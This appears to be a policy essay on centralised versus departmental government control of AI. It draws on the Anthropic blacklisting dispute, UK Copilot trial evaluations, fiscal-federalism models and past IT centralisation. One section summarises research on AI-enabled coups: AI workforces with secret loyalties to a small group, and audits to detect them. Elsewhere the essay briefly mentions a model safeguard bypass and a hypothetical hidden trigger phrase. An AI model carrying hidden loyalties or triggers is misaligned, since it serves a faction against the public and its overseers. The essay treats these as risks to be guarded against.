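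Nearly three weeks after the post, several agencies still had no formal instructions. Officials didn't know whether the order covered contractors who used Claude in their own offices. Lawyers told The Hill that contractors forced to replace a subcontractor might charge the government for doing so. Nobody seems to have published a total cost.

The Pentagon, which started the dispute, had particular reason to expect trouble. An official admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. OpenAI still announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But signing a new supplier is much faster than rebuilding the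 systems that depended on the old one.

These examples suggest that an agency's losses depended mainly on whether it had another model ready and how much notice it gave its staff. Having a central reviewer would not have changed either.

### The courts, and a second interruption

Judge Lin (2026) paused the ban on 26 March, but her order left the Pentagon free to move to other providers by lawful means. The Justice Department gave notice of appeal a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

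In her final ruling in August, Lin rejected the agencies' argument that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". She found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders that the law did not authorise. However, she ruled in favour of five others on that claim, including Health and Human Services, because the record did not show that their decisions were final. A "temporary" shutdown can therefore be harder to challenge than a permanent one, even though the immediate effect on staff may be the same.

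The Pentagon won a related case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a different law. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge said the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling against the wider ban remained in effect.

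Civilian agencies had meanwhile gone back to buying Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July, and the Department of Energy's top IT official said "everybody wants" it. By late October, GSA had negotiated its new discount.

A different order interrupted supply again in June. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for all users. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, after it and Anthropic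 agreed on guardrails.

The government had a specific security concern this time, which makes the intervention easier to defend. But an order about who could use a product still took it away from people the order did not cover. A department that relied entirely on either model would have had no more warning than in February.

### When the central team changes or disappears

A central review team can also fail when the government reorganises it. The UK's 2026 reorganisation put its model testers, digital assurers and spending controllers in three different departments, and the US testing centre went through two directors in a few months. If the team only advised departments, they would get worse advice while it recovered, but if they needed its approval, they would have to stop unless somebody suspended the requirement. FedRAMP's central board left suppliers in this position when it stopped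 work for nearly a year.

A captured central team is harder to spot than an absent one because it keeps issuing decisions. Suppose ministers have promised that AI will save £1 billion, and they choose the head of the team that decides which systems are safe. The team could lower its standards without changing a written rule, and every department would receive approvals that looked the same as before. A supplier or an impatient permanent secretary can also capture a department, but 20 departments would have to be captured separately to have the same reach.

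Twenty small review teams may be easier to capture, one at a time, than one central team, and fewer journalists and MPs will be watching each of them. A single team with published decisions and protected funding could well be more independent than a reviewer who works down the corridor from the project manager. Its independence depends largely on who can dismiss the head of the team and whether outsiders can read the reasons for its decisions.

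### Control of government AI by a few people

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, has raised a more alarming version of this worry. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep running the country, so a plot can collapse if enough of them refuse. AI systems that can do this work would reduce the need for their cooperation. The leaders of a government or company could then make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of the law. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to find, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for hacking,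 strategy or weapons design to itself.

For an ordinary department, the equivalent would be AI agents that handle benefits, tax and licensing cases under instructions from one central office. If that office told the agents to delay cases from a group the government disliked, no caseworker would have to agree. David Mason's objection did not stop Robodebt, but he was there to object and leave a record.

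The argument is sound for checks that depend on people being able to refuse, but it is less clear how much it applies to central gatekeeping. A team that can only refuse permission cannot instruct the systems it approves, and controlling a letter-sorting tool would not give anyone the power to use force. The danger grows when the same office also supplies the models, writes their instructions and controls their updates. It depends more on how much work a government gives to AI, and who can change the instructions, than on who reviews the applications.

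Another objection is that decentralisation may not spread power much, because a defence ministry controls armed force whether or not other departments choose their own AI. Letting each department approve its own AI also leaves nobody outside the defence ministry to check its systems for hidden loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors want such audits, along with rules against government AI serving partisan interests and a requirement that the military buy from several suppliers. Skilled auditors would probably have to come from a central body, so the argument by Davidson and his co-authors supports some central review as well as limits on central control.

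Sceptics can also point out that coups in established democracies are very rare, so any estimate of how far AI raises the risk is largely guesswork. Courts, legislatures and elections would still exist. The Anthropic case supports both sides. A court paused the president's order, but only after nearly a month, and the final ruling took six months. Most agencies had obeyed within days, so the court would have acted too late to stop an order that did irreversible harm in its first week.

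That dispute was partly about who should hold this kind of check. Anthropic wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. People can reasonably object to an unelected company deciding how a democracy defends itself. But if suppliers accept every lawful use, the remaining limits are laws that the same government interprets and may try to change.

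The company's veto was fairly weak in this case. Lin found that the policy was only a contractual limit, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Central buying could remove even contractual limits, because one clause would reach every agency that bought through the GSA schedule. In March, GSA proposed a standard contract term that would let the government use AI systems, including those from subcontractors, for "any lawful Government purpose". A single buyer could also insist on stronger protections, which would apply just as widely.

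### Finding every copy

A government with no central team has the opposite problem. If researchers discover that a hidden phrase in a letter makes a widely used model mark the letter as unimportant, someone has to find all the systems that run the model and repair them or turn them off.

Suppose 20 departments use the model, and each has a 90% chance of finding and disabling its own copy within a week. The chance that all 20 succeed is only 12%, and on average two copies are still running after the week. Even if each department has a 99% chance, there is an 18% chance that at least one copy survives. A central list would show which departments had not answered, though someone would still have to find the copies.

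The February order showed how hard the search can be even when the president demands it. FedScoop checked the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products. Veterans Affairs had a security tool from Andesite AI that reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so an official searching a list of contracts for "Anthropic" would probably have missed it. The UK would struggle too, because it has no central record of the models its departments use.

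Suppliers can do some of this work when they run the model on their own computers. When Anthropic removed two models in June, the change took effect for every user at once, and no one in government had to search for where the models were in use. But Lin found that the company could not access, alter or shut down models already deployed on Pentagon systems. Suppliers also have no such control over open-weight models that a department has downloaded. In both cases only the government can switch the models off, so it needs to know where they are.

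A central team that can stop a system everywhere can also disrupt many departments at once. If it shuts down a letter-sorting system in 20 departments because of a reported flaw, each will need enough caseworkers that morning to read and sort the letters without it, even if the report turns out to be a false alarm.

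## What makes departmental AI use an experiment

If 20 departments each choose their own letter-sorting tool, they could find out which tool works best. If they all share one, they have nothing to compare it with. This is a large part of the case for decentralised experimentation, but departments learn very little just by buying different products. Their use of AI is an experiment only if it meets four conditions:

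- **Variety:** departments try different things.
- **Comparison:** each department measures its results against what would have happened otherwise, for example in an office that carried on without the tool.
- **Sharing:** the findings reach other departments early enough to affect their decisions.
- **Stopping:** departments end the trials that fail.

Variety alone doesn't make uncoordinated adoption an experiment. If 20 departments buy 20 tools, ask their staff whether they like them, and renew all 20 contracts, some of the tools may be excellent and others harmful, but nobody will know which. Wiseman and Owen make a similar complaint about American states in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, calling the states' reputation as policy laboratories a "mythology". They prefer to grade policy experiments by their rigor.

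### Local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places. The people who have it can use it only if they also make the decisions. For example, a caseworker may know that letters from a certain advice centre usually mean that an eviction is days away. A central team could test a letter-sorting tool for months without thinking to check how it ranks those letters.

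This is a good reason to let departments design and judge their own trials, but it doesn't explain how anyone else would learn from them. In Hayek's argument, prices spread this kind of knowledge. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. Departments have no equivalent, so if one discovers that a tool misreads handwritten letters, the others will go on using it until somebody tells them.

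A department's local knowledge also tends not to extend to other departments. Suppose a benefits office shares its urgency rankings with a housing office, which uses them to decide whom to visit. The benefits office may have checked the rankings carefully for its own purposes and still not know that mistakes in them are delaying visits to people at risk of losing their homes.

### Differing needs

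In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates formalised the argument from differing needs as the decentralisation theorem. The theorem applies to a public good that benefits only the people in the area that provides it, and that costs central and local government the same to provide in any given amount. If each local government provides the efficient amount for its area, the result is at least as good as if central government provided any single amount everywhere.

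The proof is short. Let Wᵢ(z) be the net benefit to area i from an amount z, and let zᵢ* be the amount that makes it largest. Then, for any uniform amount z:

W₁(z₁*) + … + Wₙ(zₙ*) ≥ W₁(z) + … + Wₙ(z)

Every term on the left is the largest that area can have, so no term on the right can beat it.

If we replace areas with departments, z could be the hours a week that staff spend checking an AI tool's output. The theorem then fails if one department's checking affects another. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate in which local choice is better when such spillovers are weak, and central provision is better when they are strong.

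In a small example, two departments each get a net benefit of az − z²/2 from z hours of their own checking, where a is 6 for one and 10 for the other. Because they exchange data, each hour of checking also gives the other department a benefit of s. If the departments decide for themselves, they ignore s and choose 6 and 10 hours. A centre that had to set one figure for both would choose 8 + s hours.

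If s is 1, the total benefit is 84 when the departments choose and 81 under the central rule. If s is 3, it is 116 when they choose and 121 under the central rule. The two arrangements tie when s is 2, half the gap between the hours the departments would choose for themselves. Departments with very different needs should therefore choose for themselves unless their mistakes do a lot of damage elsewhere.

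The theorem compares local choice with a uniform central policy, but central gatekeeping need not be uniform. A central team that judges each case could let one department check for 6 hours and the other for 10. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against making everyone use the same assistant than against case-by-case approval, unless the central team knows too little about each department to treat them differently.

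### Many trials at once

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that people have since used this argument in the Supreme Court to defend state policies on issues from medical marijuana to gun-free school zones. By the same argument, 20 departments can test 20 ideas for using AI in the time a central team takes to test one.

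A successful trial helps everyone who can copy it, so each department would prefer somebody else to pay. Suppose two departments with identical needs can each run a £40,000 trial that has a 50% chance of success. A tool that works is worth £100,000 to each of them, and either can copy the other's for free. If only one department runs a trial, its expected net gain is £10,000, while the other's is £50,000 because it doesn't pay for the trial.

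A second trial helps only if it succeeds and the first fails, which happens 25% of the time. It is therefore worth £50,000 to the two departments together, which is more than it costs. But it is worth only £25,000 to the department that pays for it, which is less than it costs, so neither department will run it.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, modelled this problem with regions that choose between a familiar policy and an uncertain one. A central government experiments more than the regions would if a policy that works in one region is very likely to work in the others. In that case the regions gain most by waiting for each other's results, while the centre gains most by testing the policy. Adding regions also favours central experimentation. But local governments may experiment more when there are several new policies to try, because each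 learns more from testing a different policy than from repeating its neighbour's trial.

On this reasoning, a central trial suits tools for summarising meetings, because meetings are much the same everywhere, while departments should run their own trials of tools for specialised casework. Strumpf also assumes that the centre must impose one policy on every region, partly because American states have powers of their own. Government departments have no such powers, so the centre could ask each to test something different, without departments waiting for each other's results.

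In the model in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013), two district governments with different needs each choose which version of a policy to test and whether to pay for a trial. After seeing both results, each keeps its own version or adopts the other's. The less the other's version suits a district, the less the district gains by adopting it. The two would do best overall if each tested a version fairly close to its neighbour's needs. In the model, however, each picks a version its neighbour will find awkward to copy, even if that version suits its own needs less well, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial.

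Few officials are likely to plan this. A benefits office that builds a letter-sorting tool around its own case codes is probably just trying to make it work, but the tax office still can't use the result.

Callander and Harstad find that a central government can help by announcing that it will later choose one policy for everyone. Each district then has a reason to test something that others could use, because it wants its own policy to be chosen. But some districts then get a policy that suits them badly. With AI, everyone would also depend on the same product.

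In both models, governments can see how their neighbours' trials turned out, but real governments can also copy a policy without knowing whether it works. Strumpf writes that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typing errors.

### Three evaluations of one assistant

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a cross-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In the trial, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations received licences (GDS, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Everyone had the same product, so the trial had little variety.

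Two of the 12 organisations also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to staff it picked at random, and reported the results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions ran a longer trial, until March 2025, and published *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

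| Evaluation | Evidence from users | Comparison with non-users | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 survey responses | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries, mostly covering one week | A few interviews and observed tasks | From 1.3 hours saved per document drafted to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 survey responses | 2,535 survey responses | 19 minutes, averaged over eight tasks |

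Near the end of the trial, GDS asked people to choose a range for the time they saved each day, and used the midpoint of each range. About 36% of licence holders answered. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average would have been about 9 minutes instead of 26. Nine minutes is surely too low, but enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply, so 26 may be too high. In UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a minister told MPs that the experiment had used "a robust methodology", but that overstates the strength of a survey with no comparison group.

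The business department asked people to record each task, how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It then counted the time as lost if they didn't use the output, or if they did the task only because they had Copilot. This made a big difference for some tasks, such as generating an image, which appeared to save 1.5 hours before the adjustment and to waste half an hour after it.

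The department also watched 11 people do set tasks with or without Copilot. Users summarised reports more accurately than non-users, and took about 13 minutes compared with 42. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. They made slides faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while non-users scored 5. These groups had only two or three people, so one unusually skilled person could have changed the result.

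The business department found no robust evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, although it collected little data on this. This doesn't contradict GDS's finding that staff saved 26 minutes, because a person can save time on an email and use it for a lunchtime walk, as some interviewees did.

The usage figures also differ less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. GDS counted about 80% of licence holders as active users, meaning they had used Copilot in the previous 30 days. The business department found that about 30% used it on an average working day and 64% in an average week.

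The second evaluation was useful because the diaries suggest that a department would do better to start with people who write and summarise a lot. With only GDS's survey, it might have concluded that every member of staff should have a licence. The diaries also recorded a time saving for data analysis, but the observed tasks suggested the opposite, so a department should test that use before relying on it. The business department warns that readers can't compare its findings with other departments', because each department chose its own aims and methods. Nobody can tell whether its staff gained less from Copilot or whether it counted more strictly.

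The Department for Work and Pensions came closest to a real comparison, but its result should be read with caution. Before any adjustment, Copilot users reported spending 10 minutes less on each task than non-users. The difference rose to 19 minutes only when analysts adjusted for how interested people had been in AI. The department explains this by saying that keen staff tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway. This may be right, but the department asked users about their earlier interest after they had used Copilot for months, when a good experience could have changed how they remembered it.

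The 19 minutes is also an average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes. Together the estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. The 19 minutes isn't comparable with GDS's 26, which is an estimate for the whole day.

The Department for Work and Pensions also took ten months after the trial ended to publish its evaluation. By then, it had given all its staff a free version of Copilot that the evaluation did not cover.

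### Coding assistants and the AI Exemplars

The Government Digital Service (GDS) also tested AI coding assistants for three months in 2024. It distributed 1,900 licences for GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist across more than 50 public sector organisations, according to its *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). Users reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day, or 28 days a year.

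This trial was more varied than the Copilot one because it covered two products and many kinds of organisation. However, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, a press release from the science department (DSIT), shows that people redeemed only about 1,270 of the licences. If the unredeemed licences saved no time, the average saving was about 38 minutes per licence. A department that pays for licences in advance should use this lower figure unless it can take back unused ones.

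GDS did well at sharing, since it wanted the results to become the "backbone" of other organisations' business cases. That makes it more important to know how much of the estimated 56 minutes is real, because if the estimate is too high, every business case that relies on it will be wrong in the same direction.

The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars were a broader set of projects, which the Government Digital Service described as a "test-and-learn" portfolio. Its June review, *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), reported that departments had shown they could find useful applications and pilot them. AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, and an NHS fund had supported millions of scans.

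Expanding the pilots was slow and took a lot of staff time. Teams struggled to show early on that their projects were worth the money, had trouble with procurement, and often found their data weren't ready. Departments also repeatedly did similar work in parallel. GDS plans to support a smaller number of large projects instead, including a national AI tutoring programme.

Departments did the same work at the same time here, although economic theory predicts that they will wait for one another. One likely reason is that they couldn't easily see each other's results, so they had little to gain by waiting. The prime minister's backing may also have discouraged waiting. If the first reason is right, better sharing would reduce the repeated work but give departments more reason to let others go first.

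Some repetition is useful. If two departments test the same tool in the same way and get the same result, a third can be more confident about buying it. The repetition in the Exemplars programme was probably less useful, because teams struggled to measure value at all.

The review names no project that a department stopped because it didn't work. A portfolio of real experiments should include some failures, and other departments would benefit from hearing about them. GDS's move to fewer, larger projects also gives up some variety. Consolidation makes sense for shared obstacles such as procurement and legal advice, but a national tutoring programme built on the wrong design will be harder to abandon than a pilot in ten schools.

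### AI use that nobody approved

Staff can also try AI without telling anyone. A caseworker whose department has blocked every AI assistant can still open one on a personal phone and type in the details of a letter. This use may be varied and inventive, but nobody measures it, the caseworker has good reason not to share what they learn, and the department can't stop use it doesn't know about.

The business department's evaluation shows that staff may know little about the rules. Some Copilot users had not read the security guidance, and others confused the licensed version with Copilot Chat, which has different protections. Many who were unsure became too cautious and used the tool less than they could have. Most of the non-users interviewed knew almost nothing about acceptable-use policies.

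Nobody in those interviews mentioned using Copilot in a way that broke the rules, but this is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the interviewers worked for the same department. A department could get more honest answers by asking staff whether they have used an unapproved tool and having each person toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Because a yes could come from the coin, it wouldn't identify anyone who had broken the rules. If 60% say yes, about 20% of staff have used an unapproved tool.

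Strict gatekeeping probably prevents some experiments and hides others. Trials that need the department's case files, a contract or a connection to its software can't easily go ahead without permission, and these are the trials a department can best measure. A ban does less to stop staff from using AI on their phones, particularly if the approval queue means waiting months for an official alternative.

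A ban may still be worthwhile even if it leads some staff to hide their use. If it reduces the number of users from 1,000 to 200, it reduces the total harm unless each hidden user does more than five times as much harm as an open one. That is possible if hidden users put claimants' details into a consumer product, but unlikely if they are only correcting the grammar in a speech. A department can reduce the temptation to hide use by supplying an approved assistant and letting staff register small trials quickly, much as US agencies record pilots that are exempt from the full safeguards.

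### How a centre can make trials useful to others

A central team could start by getting departments to measure the same things. Before a trial begins, departments would need to agree on a few common questions, record how long the work takes without the tool, and note which version of the tool they are using. The Australian Government found that its Copilot trial results were harder to interpret because agencies had started at different stages and used different versions.

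Departments could also allocate scarce licences by lottery. The Department for Work and Pensions gave them out first come, first served, often to people nominated by a manager or colleague, so its users were much keener on AI than its non-users. If it had drawn names from a list of volunteers, those who missed out would have been an equally keen comparison group, at almost no extra cost.

The centre would also have to help pay for some trials. In the example of the two departments, the second trial costs £40,000 but is worth only £25,000 to the department that would run it. A central grant of a little over £15,000 would make the trial worthwhile for that department, and the two departments together would still gain more than the trial costs. Agrawal and colleagues describe matching grants of this kind, in which the centre pays a larger share when more of the benefit goes to others. The centre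 could require the department to test something its neighbours aren't already testing and to publish the result even if the tool fails.

To run an experiment, a department has to decide in advance what would count as failure, but nobody needs a veto over what it tries. A department testing a letter-sorting tool, for example, might agree to switch it off if it misses more urgent letters than experienced caseworkers do, and set a date for checking. Without such a rule, a disappointing pilot can continue for years because nobody has a reason to end it.

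## What happened when governments centralised their IT

Governments were moving control of ordinary IT between departments and the centre long before they faced the same choice about AI. The results are hard to interpret because governments rarely decided in advance what would count as failure. But auditors have examined several of these reforms closely, and researchers have compared American states that made different choices.

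### What would count as better

Centralising IT could cut costs, help more projects succeed, protect systems from attack, improve services, or speed things up. A reform can do well on one of these and badly on another. A single email system that replaces dozens may be cheaper and easier to defend, but a department that needs a special feature may wait longer for it.

Governments also tend to centralise after something has gone wrong, which makes the reform look better than it is. Canada's Auditor General warned in 2010 that the federal government's ageing computers could break down, and the government announced a central IT department the next year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Information Technology Shared Services* (2015). Suppose a state's annual IT costs vary randomly between $80 million and $120 million, and it centralises after a $120 million year. Costs will probably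 fall the next year even if the reform does nothing, and the central team can claim the difference as a saving.

A government that centralised its IT as cloud computing spread may credit its new structure with savings that came from the technology. *Centralization and Decentralization Decisions* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2020) describes how control has shifted back and forth as technology changed. Mainframes required central control in the 1960s, personal computers let local units buy their own machines in the 1980s, and cloud computing has favoured the centre again.

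Leadership may also affect the results. Pang, who studies government IT at Temple University, links vacancies in senior agency posts to slower spending on modernisation and more security breaches. If a governor centralises IT and hires an able person to run it at the same time, it is hard to tell which change helped.

Those who claim savings usually calculate the figures themselves, as GDS did for its spend controls. Montana SITSD (2024), the state's own IT division, argued for consolidation by citing savings in other states of $250 million a year in Colorado, $283 million in Oklahoma, $200 million in Utah and $75 million in Louisiana's first year. Colorado's figure was a projection and Oklahoma's an estimate, but Utah's came from an outside firm, Ernst & Young.

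### Forty-five American states

American states are useful to compare because they do similar jobs with different structures. Route Fifty's *Centralizing State IT Functions Gains Momentum* (2021) put New York, Utah and Oklahoma among the most centralised, and Texas and Florida among the least.

The most useful comparison is the study by Denford and colleagues, which used a 2005 survey of the powers of each state's chief information officer (CIO), the official in charge of IT. The survey covered twelve areas, including standards, budgets, hiring and project management. In each area, a CIO might have any of three powers: recommending what agencies should do, approving what they did, and managing the work directly. The researchers gave a state one-third of a point for each power its CIO had in each area. Minnesota's CIO had all three powers in eleven areas, while Maine's had only the power to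 approve in eleven.

The researchers used a statistical analysis to sort eight of the areas into three groups: standards and policies, budgets and staff, and planning and project management. They adjusted for population and counted a state as centralised in a group if it scored above the median. They then checked which states appeared in a 2006 ranking of the best users of technology. They published their results as ratios, from which readers can work out the number of states.

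| What the state centralised | States | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 13 | 11 |
| Standards and projects | 5 | 4 |
| Standards and budgets | 3 | 3 |
| Budgets and projects | 3 | 3 |
| One group or none | 21 | 5 |

Of the 24 states that centralised at least two groups, 21 (88%) were high performers, compared with 5 of the other 21 (24%). It didn't seem to matter which two groups a state centralised, though the numbers are too small to be sure. These counts give 26 high performers, although the ranking was of the top 25 states, perhaps because of a tie.

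The ranking is the weakest part of the study. Each state's governor and CIO filled in the questionnaire together, and a CIO who ran all of the state's IT would have had more to report. A centralised state might also do well almost by definition on two of the four things the ranking measured, leadership and infrastructure. Well-run states may also have been more likely to centralise, so the study doesn't show that a badly run state would improve by centralising.

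The scoring also doesn't isolate the power to approve or refuse, which matters most for central gatekeeping. A CIO with only that power scored the same as one who could only give advice, so we can't tell from the study whether a veto helped.

Denford and colleagues followed up a 1999 study by Sambamurthy and Zmud of eight large companies. One centralised its IT decisions, three left them to divisions or managers, and four centralised infrastructure but left decisions about how to use IT to divisions or line managers. All eight were very good at IT. Any of these arrangements can evidently work in a company, but a study with no bad performers can't show which works most often. Denford and colleagues also cite the management researchers Weill and Ross for the view that an organisation should not treat control of IT as indivisible.

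In an article for Brookings, one of the three researchers argued for abandoning decentralised control of IT. The article cites reviews of decentralisation in general, which found that moving political and financial power to lower levels had worked, while moving administration had mixed or negative results. These findings give some support to central IT, although the reviews cover many kinds of public services.

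### More power for agency CIOs

The US Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) in December 2014. The law was meant to reduce wasteful spending and make more projects succeed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Current State of Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform and Management* (2017). The CIO Council's *State of Federal IT Report* describes it as strengthening the authority of agency chief information officers (CIOs), a post that Congress had created in 1996. Later AI rules relied on chief AI officers in much the same way.

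This looks like centralisation to a small bureau inside a large department, but like local control to OMB, because the department still makes its own decisions.

Congress grades agencies on how well they follow the law. In July 2020 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Biannual IT Scorecard* (2020) gave one A, nine Bs and fourteen Cs. These grades are a poor guide to whether the law worked. They partly measure incremental development, the sensible practice of building software in small stages, but an agency can do this and still produce something nobody wants. The large agencies also came under the law at the same time, so there is no obvious group to compare them with.

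In federal records on projects and staff, bureaus with more IT managers and supervisors finished their projects with shorter delays, but the advantage was smaller in bureaus with many projects under way. This suggests that a project benefits from having enough capable people close to it. The finding doesn't support moving those people to the centre, where each would probably have more projects to watch.

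### Sharing servers and sharing software

Two departments can keep their files in the same data centre without agreeing on much else. Sharing a payroll program is harder, because nurses and office clerks work under different pay rules and the software has to handle all of them.

Some states have centralised equipment but left applications to individual agencies. In Kansas, the central IT office planned to run data centres and security while agencies kept their own applications, according to the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Executive Branch IT Consolidation* (2019). The office adopted four of a consultant's five recommendations for consolidation and postponed the one on applications.

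Illinois began centralising its IT but stopped partway. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that the state's CIO claimed savings of roughly $70 million from a new data centre and two data tools. The state was also moving IT staff from 38 agencies into a central department, but a new CIO halted the transfers in 2019 in favour of a model that left agencies with more control.

### Shared Services Canada

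Canada also centralised equipment but left applications to departments. From 2011, Shared Services Canada took over email, data centres and networks for 43 departments, which remained responsible for their own applications and data. In 2013 the agency adopted a plan to replace 485 data centres with seven by 2020.

Shared Services Canada's email project had a budget of C$82 million and a deadline of 31 March 2015. By that date, it had moved about 3,000 of more than 500,000 mailboxes. The agency expected the new system to cost C$72 million a year to run, down from C$128 million. The government cut the agency's annual budget by the C$56 million difference from 2015–16, when almost all mailboxes were still on the old systems.

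That saving also left out what departments spent on the move. An independent review estimated this at C$500,000 to C$5 million per department, which would total C$21.5 million to C$215 million for 43 departments. The top of that range is more than twice the project's official budget.

The Auditor General could not establish whether services had got better or worse, because Shared Services Canada had not recorded how well they worked before it took over. Officials said the departments' own information was too incomplete to do this. That may be true, but it means nobody could have shown whether the reform had succeeded or failed.

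On 24 March 2014, Shared Services Canada changed an emergency radio network in Saskatchewan to match its common standard and accidentally disabled a critical feature. Police, ambulance and fire crews across the province lost radio contact for 40 minutes. The department shared responsibility for the service with the national police force, but the two had no written agreement about how to make changes. The Auditor General thought proper testing with the police could have prevented the outage. The Daejeon fire in South Korea was a much larger shared failure, but in Saskatchewan the central team caused the outage by standardising a system without checking how people used it.

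Closing the data centres took much longer than planned. By March 2023 the list of centres to close had grown to 720, and 280 of them were still open, according to *Modernizing Information Technology Systems* (2025), a report by Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts. Shared Services Canada blamed departments, which had to modernise their applications before it could move them. Work had not gone ahead on 65% of the roughly 4,500 applications that departments had chosen for modernisation. Leaving applications to departments while the centre runs the equipment avoids forcing one program on everybody, but the centre then can't finish its work until departments finish theirs.

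In March 2026 the department still had 190 old data centres, according to briefing notes published with a statement by its president, Jones (2026), in *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates*. The department promised C$318.5 million in continuing savings from its own operations, but this promise is less credible because it has not fixed the accounting weaknesses that the Auditor General found in 2015.

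### Queensland's payroll

Queensland centralised applications as well as equipment. The state wanted one agency to pay staff, pay bills and buy goods for many departments, using uniform rules and common software (Chesterman 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*). The programme began in 2003 with A$125 million in funding and a promise to save A$100 million a year by 2006, according to iTnews' *QLD scraps whole-of-Government services approach*. The state had still not achieved those savings when it announced that it would abandon the approach.

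The worst failure was the health department's payroll. The department used two products, from SAP and Infor, partly because the state had chosen them for use across government, according to Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster*. The department had about 85,000 workers and very complicated pay rules. When the payroll went live in 2010, long after the contracted date, it paid thousands of nurses the wrong amount.

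SBS's *Qld should have ended IBM contract* reported that a A$6.19 million project would cost taxpayers A$1.2 billion. The project was a disaster, but it did not simply overrun by a factor of 200, because the larger figure includes about eight years of costs.

It is less clear how far centralisation was to blame. Chesterman found that the state had appointed IBM as the main contractor hastily and purely on price, according to iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*. A department buying its own payroll system could have made the same mistake. iTnews' *Project management lessons from the QLD Health payroll inquiry* reports that an IBM executive told the inquiry the shared approach had led to "the tail wagging the dog", but IBM had an obvious interest in blaming the state's structure. Centralisation probably made things worse by favouring standard software for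 an unusually complicated payroll and by dividing the work between the health department, the contractor and a central IT agency.

Queensland kept some shared services. The Queensland Audit Office's *Delivering shared corporate services in Queensland* later examined three organisations that still provided them.

### Western Australia's shared office

Western Australia tried much the same thing, and its records are unusually complete. In 2003 the government decided to move finance, payroll and purchasing out of individual agencies. The table compares the plan for the general government office with the position in 2011, using figures from the Economic Regulation Authority's *Inquiry into the Benefits and Costs Associated with the Provision of Shared* (2011).

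| | 2003 plan | Position in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | A$68.5 million | A$189 million, plus A$212 million in operating losses |
| Yearly savings | A$40.7 million | No net savings |
| Agencies moved | All by early 2007 | 58 of 80, with 37% of the staff |
| Jobs saved in those agencies | About 180 | About 62 |
| Net value by 2010–11 | A$171 million gain | A$345 million loss |

The 2003 capital figure is in the prices of that time, but inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

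Payroll caused most of the trouble here too. The state's public servants worked under 70 different employment agreements, and the office planned to have software ready for 30 of them by April 2006 but had finished three. The government let agencies join for finance alone, which meant connecting the new finance system to a temporary payroll system. Finance and purchasing also had problems, but they worked better than payroll.

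The authority thought the underlying problem was that agencies had to use the office but had no meaningful agreement about the service it owed them. The office had little reason to improve, and agencies had no good way to hold it to account. Many agencies did not trust its figures and ran their own checks, which used up time the reform was supposed to save. Meanwhile, the treasury department had cut agencies' budgets by the expected savings, which were more than the agencies actually saved.

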